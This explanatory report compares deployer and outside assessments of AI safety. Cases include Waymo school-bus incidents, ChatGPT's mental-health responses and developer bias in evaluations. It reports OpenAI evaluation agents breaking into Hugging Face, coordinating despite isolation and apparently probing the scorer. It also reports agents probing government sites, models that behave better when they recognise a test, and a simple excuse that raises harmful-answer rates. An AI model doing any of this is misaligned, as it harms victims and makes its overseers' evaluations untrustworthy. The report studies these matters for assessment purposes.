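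On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The share of incidents after the fix may sound worse for Waymo than it is, because the period after the fix could be several times as long as the period between the faulty release and the fix, and more people were looking for violations by then. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before a fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about 73%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came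 After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation with the real numbers. They can still conclude that the November fix did not end the problem.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both this and NHTSA's finding could be true if later changes worked where the first had not. But a citation requires a camera or an officer, many cities may have neither near a given bus, and the period since March includes the summer holidays. Waymo would give stronger evidence by publishing every violation its own monitoring has found since March, along with the number of stopped school buses its cars encountered.

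### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

Waymo knew which cars were its own, but in July 2026 OpenAI had not yet linked an attack to its own systems when the victim made it public. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried it out.

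On 17 July, Hugging Face knew of one such attack, while OpenAI could honestly have said it knew of none by its own agents. A deployer can therefore be sincere in saying it knows of no incidents even though a large one took place days earlier. The dates do not show whether OpenAI would have found the attack without Hugging Face's disclosure.

On 26 August, OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their reports. Fortune (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) adds that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the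 answers.

The agreement about numbers is reassuring, but it would be weaker confirmation if all the investigators worked from the same logs, because a gap in those logs would affect every count. METR's judgement about purpose adds more, because investigators can interpret the same messages differently. Hugging Face's server records are the better check on what the agents did once inside, but only the agents' own transcripts are likely to show why they did it.

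Other cases took longer to become public. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer (Associated Press, September 2026). Outsiders cannot tell from the disclosure date how much of the delay came from failing to notice the probing and how much from investigating it or deciding what to publish. To judge OpenAI's monitoring, they would need to know when the first access happened, when someone at OpenAI or the affected site first noticed it, and when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

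Some victims learn of an attack only because a tester tells them. Axios reports that the AI Security Institute worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to notify users the models had interacted with. Those users could hardly have reported the incident before then. A search of victims' complaints would have found nothing, but that would not have been evidence that the models had behaved well.

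### Estimating the cases that nobody found

When both the deployer and outsiders have lists of cases, investigators can use the overlap between the lists to estimate the total number of cases. This method, called capture–recapture, was developed by biologists to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

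Suppose a deployer finds 400 cases of fraud on its service in a month. Victims' groups find 150, and 60 cases are on both lists. The deployer therefore found 60 of the outsiders' 150 cases, or 40%. If it found the same share of all cases, then its 400 are 40% of the total:

N ≈ 400 × 150 / 60 = 1,000

Together the lists contain 400 + 150 − 60 = 490 different cases, so the estimate implies that about 510 are on neither list. Random variation alone would put the total anywhere from roughly 820 to 1,170.

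The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. In practice some cases are easy for everyone to find. A fraudster who contacts thousands of people with the same message will probably trigger the deployer's detector and also produce complaints, while one who spends weeks deceiving a single person may do neither. The following invented figures produce exactly the same two lists:

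| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Deployer finds | 300 (60%) | 100 (10%) | 400 |
| Outsiders find | 90 (18%) | 60 (6%) | 150 |
| On both lists | 54 | 6 | 60 |

The true total is 1,500, but the formula still gives 1,000. The estimate is too low because the outsiders' list has a higher proportion of easy cases than fraud as a whole, and the deployer is good at finding those. The deployer found 27% of the fraud, not the 40% the formula implies. The true total is also far outside the range of 820 to 1,170, because that range allows only for chance, not for both sides overlooking the same cases.

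If the investigators can sort cases into easy and hard before comparing lists, they can apply the formula to each group and add the results. In this example they would get 300 × 90 / 54 = 500 and 100 × 60 / 6 = 1,000, which are both correct. Real investigators know less about what makes a case hard to find, and with only six hard cases on both lists, their estimate would be very uncertain. A third list, perhaps from banks, can help them tell whether the first two tend to contain the same cases.

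The estimate can also be too high. If the deployer stops many frauds before the victims notice, those cases will be missing from the victims' list, and the overlap will be too small. Poor matching has the same effect. If investigators fail to recognise 15 of the 60 shared cases because one list uses account names and the other telephone numbers, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333.

Both lists must also come from separate searches. The 12 citations Waymo received in Austin cannot serve as Waymo's list, because they started with the district's cameras. Comparing them with the violations the district recorded would not show how well Waymo's own monitoring works. NHTSA has asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident, and the answer could provide the missing information, but the public may not see it. The counts of complaints and other reports are blank in the public copy of Waymo's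 reply to a separate NHTSA investigation, into a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### Following people who try again

Fraudsters, spies and others who deliberately misuse AI systems leave traces before and after a deployer acts against them. A ban is easier to assess if someone tracks what the banned person did next. The deployer can look for the same payment card, device or pattern of requests on new accounts, and report how many banned people returned within 30 days and how long they stayed. It will miss those who changed all of these at once, so the true share who return is higher than the share it recognises. Other platforms can sometimes help, because a fraudster who buys a new AI account may keep the same bank account or website for collecting money.

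If someone blocked by a safety measure moves to a rival product, the deployer's figures will look like a complete success. This is called displacement, and it shows up only in records that cover more than one service. Suppose that after a new filter, one assistant has 600 fewer fraud attempts a month, and two rivals together have 450 more. If the rivals would otherwise have seen no change, about 150 attempts a month ended and the other 450 moved. An assessor has to check that assumption, because fraud may have been growing everywhere. Comparing the rivals' increase with the trend in places where the filter had not yet started would help.

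Some displacement does not show up in any AI company's records. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who adapt open-weight image models on their own computers to make sexual images of children. If a hosted service blocks such requests and its users switch to a local model, every company's statistics may improve while hotlines and police keep finding new images. The block may still have worked as designed, and the extra effort may deter some people. But the service should not present the fall in requests as a fall in abuse.

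Black-market prices for getting round the safeguards are hard to interpret without sales figures. If the price of a working account rises from $20 to $100 and sales fall, accounts have probably become harder to supply. If both price and sales rise, demand has probably grown, and the higher price is not evidence that the safeguards improved. Advertised prices are unreliable because some sellers are frauds, so an investigator has to find out whether the accounts work.

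### What company threat reports let outsiders check

AI companies publish reports about misuse they discovered and stopped. The reports contain details about real offenders that no outside tester could obtain, but the companies choose which cases to include, and readers can verify some accounts much better than others.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Like a count of bans, this figure does not show how many networks OpenAI missed or what the people behind the disrupted ones did afterwards.

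Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The report is more credible than a success story would be because it was a serious admission about Anthropic's own product. But Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the file signatures and internet addresses that would let other companies search their logs for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore had to trust Anthropic for most of the account, including how much of the attack it had seen.

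Google's threat report of the same month described a case with better outside support, in which malicious software used against Ukraine sends requests to a language model while it runs and carries out the commands it gets back. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had published its own analysis of the software in July, so readers did not have to rely on Google to know that it existed. However, the software used another company's model, so the case is good evidence that attackers use language models, but not that Google's safeguards stopped anyone.

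These reports would be more useful to outsiders if companies stated, for each case, when the misuse began, when they noticed it, and whether their own detector or someone else's warning led them to it. The detector may have missed the cases that a company learned of from a victim's complaint, so labelling them lets outsiders compare them with the cases the detector found. If a company publishes technical traces, offenders who read the reports can change their methods. A company can reduce that risk by giving the traces privately to affected organisations and a national cybersecurity agency, and then publishing how many of them found matching activity in their own records.

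## Explaining why two assessments differ

When a deployer reports success and an outside assessor reports failure, it is usually quicker to find out whether they measured the same thing than to work out which of them is being dishonest, which is where readers often start. The table lists ten possible reasons for a disagreement, roughly in order of how much work it takes to check them.

| Check | Observation that would confirm it as a cause |
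|---|---|
| Version and date | The same prompts reproduce the gap when someone runs them on both versions |
| Product tier | On the same day, the same prompts fail at different rates in the app, the programming interface, or the free and paid plans |
| Cases sampled | Each side gets the other's result when it uses the other's cases |
| Definition of failure | The two definitions give different counts for the same answers |
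| Grader | Two graders with the same written definition rate the same answers differently |
| Baseline | The two results converge when both sides measure change from the same starting point |
| Chance | The uncertainty around the gap includes zero, and the gap shrinks in a larger test |
| Attacker effort | One team's failure rate climbs towards the other's as it gets more time or attempts |
| Behaviour that changes under test | The product fails less often on prompts that look like a test than on matched prompts from real use |
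| Selective reporting | A dated plan or a full set of results includes tests that the publication left out |

Published reports usually include dates and product names, so an assessor can compare them in minutes, while finding out whether a model behaves differently under test may take weeks. Checking the baseline and the role of chance takes only arithmetic, but it comes after checking the definition and the grader because there is little point in comparing counts of different things.

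A difference in method is only a possible explanation until someone shows that it moves the result in the right direction and far enough. In an invented example, a deployer finds harmful answers to 5% of prompts and outside assessors find 25%. The assessors rerun their prompts on the current version and get 19%. They get 13% when they also switch from the programming interface to the app, and 8% when they apply the deployer's definition of harm to those same answers. Version, product and definition together account for 17 of the 20 points, and chance could account for the other three. The version alone accounts for less than a third of the gap. These shares depend on the order of the steps, since changing the definition has a larger effect when there are more borderline answers to reclassify.

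### OpenAI's three figures for one update

ChatGPT's handling of mental-health crises is a good case for the whole list, because OpenAI's own figures differ from one another about as much as they differ from outsiders' figures. On 3 October 2025 the company updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which came out on 27 October, gives three results for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania:

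| Evidence | Result for the updated GPT-5 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from live traffic | 65% fewer undesired responses | GPT-5 as of 15 August |
| Clinicians' ratings (677 responses) | 39% fewer undesired responses | GPT-4o, an older model |
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Compliance up from 27% to 92% | GPT-5 as of 15 August |

Compliance on the automated test rose from 27% to 92%, so the share of answers that failed fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. (The unrounded scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) give 90%.) OpenAI does not publish the rates behind the other two results. A 39% fall could be from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, which would mean very different things for users.

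Two outside tests seemed to contradict OpenAI. The non-profit CCDH sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to each of two models, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5, the newer model, looked worse, with 63 harmful answers (53%) to GPT-4o's 52 (43%).

Shen and colleagues published the other test, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might make to ChatGPT, and matched each with a control statement of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. They sent all 158 statements to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians then rated the 474 answers as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced them. When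 the two main raters were one point apart, Shen and colleagues used the milder rating, which favours ChatGPT.

| Version | Odds of a worse rating for psychotic prompts, relative to control prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid default) | 9 | 4 to 21 |
| GPT-4o (earlier paid default) | 14 | 6 to 37 |
| Free, without an account | 43 | 18 to 113 |

These are odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of rates. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes the result for GPT-5 as nine times the rate for control prompts. But if one control prompt in ten drew a poor answer, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that five psychotic prompts in ten did, which is five times the rate. For the free version, the figure would be about eight in ten, which is still a bad result for a product people can use without an account.

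### Which ChatGPT each side tested

Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, five weeks before the update. The default model at that time scored only 27% on OpenAI's own automated test. The study's results therefore do not contradict OpenAI's claim, because both sides found that ChatGPT handled such messages badly in August. The journal published the results almost six months after the update, so a reader in March 2026 could easily take them as a verdict on the improved model. Shen and colleagues noted that at least two newer versions had come out since their test.

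CCDH's dates are less exact. Neither Quinn nor Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, says when the testing took place, but it must have happened between GPT-5's launch in August and the statement dated 14 October in MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). OpenAI replied that the study "does not reflect the latest improvements made to ChatGPT in early October". If that is right, CCDH published eleven days after the update but tested a model without it. As with the Waymo violations recorded while the company was still installing its fix, the result is fair evidence about the earlier product but weak evidence about the new one.

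OpenAI also objected that CCDH had tested GPT-5 through its programming interface (API), which lacks some of the ChatGPT app's protections. For instance, the app had been passing sensitive conversations to safer models since September, and an API test would miss that. MLex's summary nevertheless applies the result to GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT", which an API test cannot establish.

The objection is reasonable, but it cannot explain all of the failures. In its September test of the reporting form, CCDH used an ordinary account and still obtained instructions for very low-calorie diets and fictional suicide notes from GPT-5. However, that test cannot show how often the app fails.

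A later audit suggests how large the difference between app and API can be. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried the same multi-step attacks on ChatGPT through both, and succeeded in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app. With 60 attempts on each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the app mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the API, so they could not tell whether the app's protections or the different model made it safer. A parent choosing an app needs only the 38% figure, but a company that credits its filters for the improvement has to separate their effect from that of the model.

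### What each side counted

CCDH did not test responses to psychosis or mania, so its results cannot contradict OpenAI's figures for those conditions. The nearest comparison is with OpenAI's results for self-harm and suicide. The company reports 65% fewer undesired responses in live traffic, 52% fewer as rated by clinicians, and a rise in compliance from 77% to 91% in automated evaluations. OpenAI's announcement has no figures for eating disorders or substance abuse, which make up much of CCDH's test.

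OpenAI's three figures also come from different kinds of conversation. The live-traffic estimate covers only conversations that OpenAI's detection system found, and OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. If the system mostly finds people who state their delusions openly, the 65% applies mostly to them. OpenAI built its automated test around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, which exaggerates improvement. On two older sets of self-harm prompts in the *Addendum*, failures fell by 44% and 47%, about half the improvement on the new psychosis set. Because the harms differ, the comparison does not show how much the choice of cases contributed, but it is a reason not to apply the 89% to ordinary use.

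The definitions of failure differ too. CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it gave information that could enable self-harm or an eating disorder, or presented such behaviour as normal. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completion", a method that trains the model to help as much as it safely can instead of simply refusing. An answer that discusses a dangerous diet with warnings attached may be what that method is meant to produce and still count as harmful under CCDH's definition. Neither definition is unreasonable, but under CCDH's, a model that discusses a subject will tend to have more failures than one that declines to.

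OpenAI defines its 92% score inconsistently. Its announcement describes the score as the share of answers that comply with desired behaviour, while the *Addendum* describes it as the share without content that OpenAI's policies disallow. An answer can avoid disallowed content and still be a poor response to someone in a psychotic episode, for example by changing the subject. If the *Addendum* is accurate, the automated test is less demanding than the announcement implies.

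### When graders disagree

The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who each mark half the answers as undesirable at random will agree about half the time. On that assumption, 74% agreement, the middle of the range, is about midway between chance and perfect agreement.

Random errors in ratings also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose every answer has a correct rating and each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random. Two clinicians will then agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, which is in the middle of OpenAI's range. If the true share of undesired answers falls from 40% to 10%, a clinician will on average report

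before: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 43%

after: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

The true fall is 75%, but the ratings show only 49%. Such errors could explain part of the gap between the clinicians' 39% and OpenAI's larger figures. They may not explain all of it, because clinicians may also disagree about what good care is, in which case there is no correct rating.

OpenAI's automated grader may be more consistent, but OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained to follow a guide will score well on a test that applies it, even where the guide is wrong. The company could measure this effect by having the automated grader score the 677 responses clinicians already rated. If the grader also found about 39% fewer undesired responses, the grader would not be the reason for the gap.

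Differences in grading may also explain the largest conflict between outside tests. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CCDH's prompts on GPT-5 through the API, 100 times each, and used a language model to grade the answers. The grader rated 20% of them as harmful, compared with 53% in CCDH's test. When the team added "This is for a presentation" after each prompt, the share rose to 31%, still far below 53%. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, or CCDH may have applied a stricter standard. If both teams graded the same 120 answers and their results still differed by 20 or 30 percentage points, grading would be the main cause.

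Graders agree more when they answer a narrower question. Psychologists working with Stamatis and colleagues agreed on 97% of 343 real conversations when deciding whether the user showed signs of suicide or self-harm risk and whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. Those questions are easier to answer than whether a response was desirable, but they leave out much of what makes a response good. For example, a chatbot could pass by including a hotline number below advice that feeds a delusion.

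Two assessments can also differ because their graders see different amounts of the conversation. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between people in crisis and four models, including GPT-5. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5, judged each answer without seeing the earlier conversation and rated 37% of answers as making the situation worse. That figure combines all four models, so it is not a failure rate for ChatGPT. Grading each answer alone keeps the judgements separate, but a reply that looks kind on its own may confirm a belief that the user has been building up for an hour. A grader from the same family as a tested model might also miss the same problems as that model.

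### Baselines and chance

OpenAI's clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, while the live-traffic and automated figures compare it with August's GPT-5. If all three comparisons had used the same cases and graders, the updated model would produce 61% as many undesired responses as GPT-4o and 35% as many as August's GPT-5. Both can be true only if August's GPT-5 produced 1.74 times as many undesired responses as GPT-4o (0.61 / 0.35). So if the different baselines fully explain the gap, GPT-5 was considerably worse than GPT-4o at launch, and part of the October update's improvement only reversed that decline.

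That would support CCDH's finding, on a different subject, that GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor. Shen and colleagues' results slightly favour GPT-5, since GPT-5 Auto had a lower odds ratio than GPT-4o, but the intervals overlap too much for the test to rank them. GPT-5 Auto can also send a message to a slower reasoning model, while OpenAI's baseline was the quick default model alone. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing either clinicians' ratings of August's GPT-5 or GPT-4o's score on the automated test.

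Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 39% and 65%. If clinicians rated about the same number of responses from each model and found 40% of GPT-4o's undesirable, the 95% interval around the 39% fall would run from roughly 23% to 51%.

In CCDH's comparison, chance could be the whole story. The difference between 63 and 52 harmful answers out of 120 is 9 percentage points, and treating the two sets of answers as separate samples gives a 95% interval of

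0.092 ± 1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) = 0.092 ± 0.126

or about −3 to +22 points. GPT-5 might have been slightly safer than GPT-4o on such prompts, or much worse. But both models received the same prompts, so the proper test is a paired one, which needs the result for each prompt.

Stamatis and colleagues describe CCDH's set as 30 prompts, so the 120 answers may include repeated answers to the same prompts. If they do, even a paired test would understate the uncertainty.

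Earlier work by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) gives another reason for caution. For *Fake Friend* (2025), CCDH researchers sent 60 prompts on the same subjects to GPT-4o through the API, 20 times each, and labelled 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) as harmful. A few months later, CCDH reported the same share for GPT-5 and described it as worse than GPT-4o. GPT-5 was 9 points worse in the direct comparison, but no different when compared with GPT-4o's result in *Fake Friend*. The direct comparison is better because both models got the same prompts, but the choice of prompts evidently affects the score as much as the choice between these two models.

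CCDH also found that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, against 9% for GPT-4o, a difference much too large to be chance. But the 9% is hard to reconcile with *Fake Friend*, in which GPT-4o added follow-up suggestions to 297 of its harmful answers, or at least 25% of all its answers. The prompts, the labelling or the model must have changed between the two tests. Encouragement is also not always harmful. In the September test, GPT-5 followed one answer by offering to draw up a safer diet than the one it had just described.

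### Newer models and simple tricks

Tests of later models do not show a steady improvement. Stamatis and colleagues also ran CCDH's prompts on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support:

| Model | Harmful answers to the original prompts | After "This is for a presentation" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% |
| Ash | 6% | 12% |

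The API versions appear to have become much worse after GPT-5 and then recovered a little, but Stamatis and colleagues left each model's reasoning effort at its default setting. If OpenAI set a lower default for the later models, some of the change could come from that rather than from the models' training.

The right-hand column is a small test of attacker effort. Adding a five-word excuse raised the failure rate by 10 points for GPT-5 and 17 for GPT-5.1, but did not raise it for GPT-5.2. A deployer could fairly object to comparing its results for plain questions with an outsider's results for elaborate attacks. It has less reason to object here, because a 13-year-old could think of this excuse without help. The objection does not apply to Shen and colleagues' test, because they sent the statements without any tricks.

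*Beyond Simulations* has six authors, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company also helped to fund a fifth author's research. These ties are a reason to be careful with Ash's lead over its rivals, but less of a reason to doubt the low figure for GPT-5, because that figure makes a competitor look better than CCDH's did. The researchers tested every model, including Ash, without its product's extra safeguards. This is even-handed, but it means that the figures do not describe ChatGPT as people use it.

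Their results about Ash's real users are less reassuring than they first appear. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six with signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that Ash fails to offer these resources when needed in at most 0.5% of conversations. That is correct across all conversations, but most of them involve no risk. Among conversations in which someone is at risk, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

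University researchers judged GPT-5.2 more favourably. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes their April 2026 preprint, from City University of New York and King's College London. They played a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and continued each conversation for 116 turns. GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest of the five models tested, while GPT-4o was among the riskiest. As the conversation went on, GPT-5.2 became more cautious, whereas GPT-4o endorsed the delusion more readily.

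This can be true alongside the 43% in the table, because the two tests measure different abilities. One covers whether a model resists a growing delusion, and the other whether it gives out risky information about self-harm, diets and drugs. OpenAI may have improved the first without improving the second. Results also differ between the tests in *Beyond Simulations*. All the models responded safely in nearly 100% of cases on two other test sets, one of plainly dangerous requests and one of attempts to argue a model out of its refusal. A company that chose only those two sets could truthfully report an almost perfect score for GPT-5.1, which failed more than half the time on CCDH's prompts.

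### Models that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with real users, which may not hold. Here, a model "recognises" a test when features typical of tests change its behaviour, whether or not it writes anything about being tested. Those features might include an unusually tidy story, a request that goes straight to the forbidden subject, or a simulated user who never makes a typing mistake.

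OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have reported since 2025 that leading models can tell test conversations from real ones at rates well above chance, though not perfectly. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably an evaluation. How often they do so varies widely between models and tests, and counting these remarks will miss cases in which a model changes its behaviour without making one. In some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

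Recognition can make internal and external results agree while both are wrong. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of test conversations, a tester will measure

0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 20% = 5.6%

The deployer measures a failure rate of 5.6%, and an independent team that writes its own prompts in the same style gets about the same result. Readers reasonably take this agreement as confirmation, but both results are too low if the model often recognises such prompts as tests and fails less often when it does. If it mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its actual failure rate is 19.1%, more than three times as high. A third team would not help unless its prompts looked more like real use.

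To check for this, a deployer can take real conversations from consenting users, remove identifying details, and have the model answer the last message again. It can then compare the failure rate with the rate for invented conversations on the same subjects and of similar difficulty. Real messages can be very different from a tester's. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later referred only to the symbols, Ash's main model detected the code but its separate safety classifier did not. Outsiders without access to real conversations can rewrite their prompts to look more natural and see whether failures increase.

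ChatGPT's live-traffic figure of 65% is the least exposed to this problem because the model was answering real people, though the figure depends on OpenAI's detector. The university study's result is more exposed because its user was simulated. GPT-5.2 grew more cautious over 116 turns, which could mean that it handles long delusional conversations well, or that the conversation looked more and more like an experiment to it. Testing it on conversations donated by people who have had such an episode would help distinguish these explanations.

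### What each side chose to emphasise

OpenAI's announcement opens with a reduction of "65-80%", measured in live traffic. Further down, it gives the smaller reductions that clinicians found, 39–52% across its three subjects. A more cautious company might have led with the clinicians' figures, because clinicians were the only graders whose judgement did not come from OpenAI's own systems. However, OpenAI did publish those figures, and the *Addendum* reports some results that got slightly worse, such as a rise from 49% to 52% in false answers to factual questions. This is some evidence that OpenAI did not publish only its successes.

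CCDH published its counts, so others can calculate that the gap might be due to chance. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, nevertheless told the press that OpenAI had delivered an "upgrade" that generates even more potential harm, a firmer conclusion than 63 against 52 can support. Readers can see which results each side emphasised, but to confirm that either side reported selectively, they would need a list of all the tests it ran and when it decided to run each one.

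### What remains in dispute

Nobody has established whether GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs when it launched. CCDH could do much to settle this, with almost no effort, by releasing its results for each prompt. Resolving the conflict between CCDH's 53% and Stamatis and colleagues' 20% for the same model name would take a little more work, because someone would have to grade a shared set of answers. Until then, the figures for GPT-5 on these subjects depend too much on the test to be used as a failure rate.

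The October update probably improved ChatGPT for people with psychosis, but the improvement could be anywhere from modest to very large. OpenAI found improvement in real traffic, in clinicians' assessments and in an automated test, and the later result for GPT-5.2 is consistent with this. However, OpenAI does not report separate results for people who use the free version without an account, where Shen and colleagues found the worst answers. Rerunning their 158 prompts on that version and having clinicians grade the answers would show whether those users are any safer, although OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2 and the rerun would describe only the latest one.

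In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", a larger claim than any of these tests could support. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 560,000 people a week. The tests graded what ChatGPT wrote and did not track whether those people recovered, sought help or got worse.

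## How much the assessor's interests change the result

Many differences between assessments come from the assessors' choices, such as which cases to test and how strictly to grade. An assessor who gains from a particular result may choose differently from one who doesn't. Researchers in education, criminology and medicine have estimated how much this changes results by comparing large numbers of evaluations. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI safety measures, so most of the evidence has to come from those fields.

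### Education, crime prevention and medicine

Education is the closest parallel, because developers and outsiders sometimes evaluate the same product. Struggling American schools that want federal improvement funding have to choose programmes with evidence of benefit, so the companies that sell these programmes have a financial interest in favourable studies.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of research on teaching programmes. For the same programme, effects were on average 1.7 times as large in studies the developer ran or paid for as in independent studies. An effect size is the difference in average test scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation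 is 15 points and a programme adds 3 points in independent studies, the effect size is 0.2. At the average ratio, it would be 0.34 in the developer's studies, or about 5 points.

The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft of this work, which covered 96 independent studies and 73 with a connection to the developer. Only 18 programmes had both kinds of study, and for those the gap was 80%. The published figure of 1.7 is therefore probably also based on a small number of programmes. Wolf's team counted a study as the developer's even if the developer had hired outside researchers to do it. In the terms used here for AI, the developer group mixes self-evaluations with contracted assessments, so the ratio does not show whether hiring an outsider makes a result more reliable.

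Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished. An independent researcher's funder usually expects a report whatever the outcome, while a company can call a failed trial a pilot and not publish it. Some studies also treated the two groups of students differently. The Hechinger Report recounts a reading specialist's story of a study that left out struggling students who hadn't finished the programme but kept struggling students in the comparison group. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it evaluated its filter but left out every conversation in which the filter timed out.

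Criminologists have found the same pattern. One team searched 50 earlier meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others). Twelve had tested whether the evaluator's influence over a programme affects the result, and 11 of those reported larger effects when the evaluator was influential or involved. The team's own analysis of 300 randomised trials had a similar result.

In medicine, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that its product worked. If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. The 1.27 compares how often results are favourable, whereas the 1.7 for education compares how large the effects are, so the lower figure does not mean that the bias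 is weaker in medicine.

### Bias or better implementation

The criminologist Manuel Eisner compared trials of four prevention programmes, including the Olweus programme against bullying and Triple P, which teaches parenting skills. Independent trials found much smaller effects than the developers' own. Eisner contrasted two explanations for such differences, and these findings are consistent with both. On the cynical view, developers bias the evaluation in favour of their own programme. On the high-fidelity view, they get better results because they run the programme properly, for instance by training staff well and noticing when someone skips a session.

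Critics of Eisner's argument added other possibilities. Developers may pick sites where they can tell that the staff will do a good job. Independent evaluators may be biased against finding any benefit. The ratio of 1.7 in education would arise if developers exaggerated the benefit by 70%, or if they were right and independent studies missed about 40% of it.

The best way to separate the explanations is to vary who runs the programme independently of who assesses it. If that isn't possible, researchers can record how faithfully staff delivered each programme and adjust for any differences, or give the same students both the developer's test and someone else's.

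Wolf and colleagues' comparison within programmes makes it unlikely that developers reported better results simply because they evaluated better programmes. They conclude in their abstract, in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), that the programmes developers evaluated "were not simply more effective" than the others. Another innocent explanation is still possible, because a developer could have delivered the same programme better than an outsider did.

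The choice of test probably accounts for part of the gap. Cheung and Slavin's study of 645 evaluations, also summarised by the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, found effects about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made themselves. A later study led by Wolf covered 373 evaluations and 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral, and again found larger effects on tests written by people with a possible stake in the programme. Differences in how faithfully staff delivered the programmes did not explain this. Sixty-seven of the evaluations used both kinds of test, and when the same students take both, better teaching cannot by itself explain why they gain more on one than the other.

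Wolf's team concluded that the two kinds of test measure partly different things, so the difference in results does not prove the cynical view. A programme might teach children the 200 words on its list but hardly improve their general reading. The developer's test of those words would accurately show that the children had learned them, but it would be misleading as a measure of their reading.

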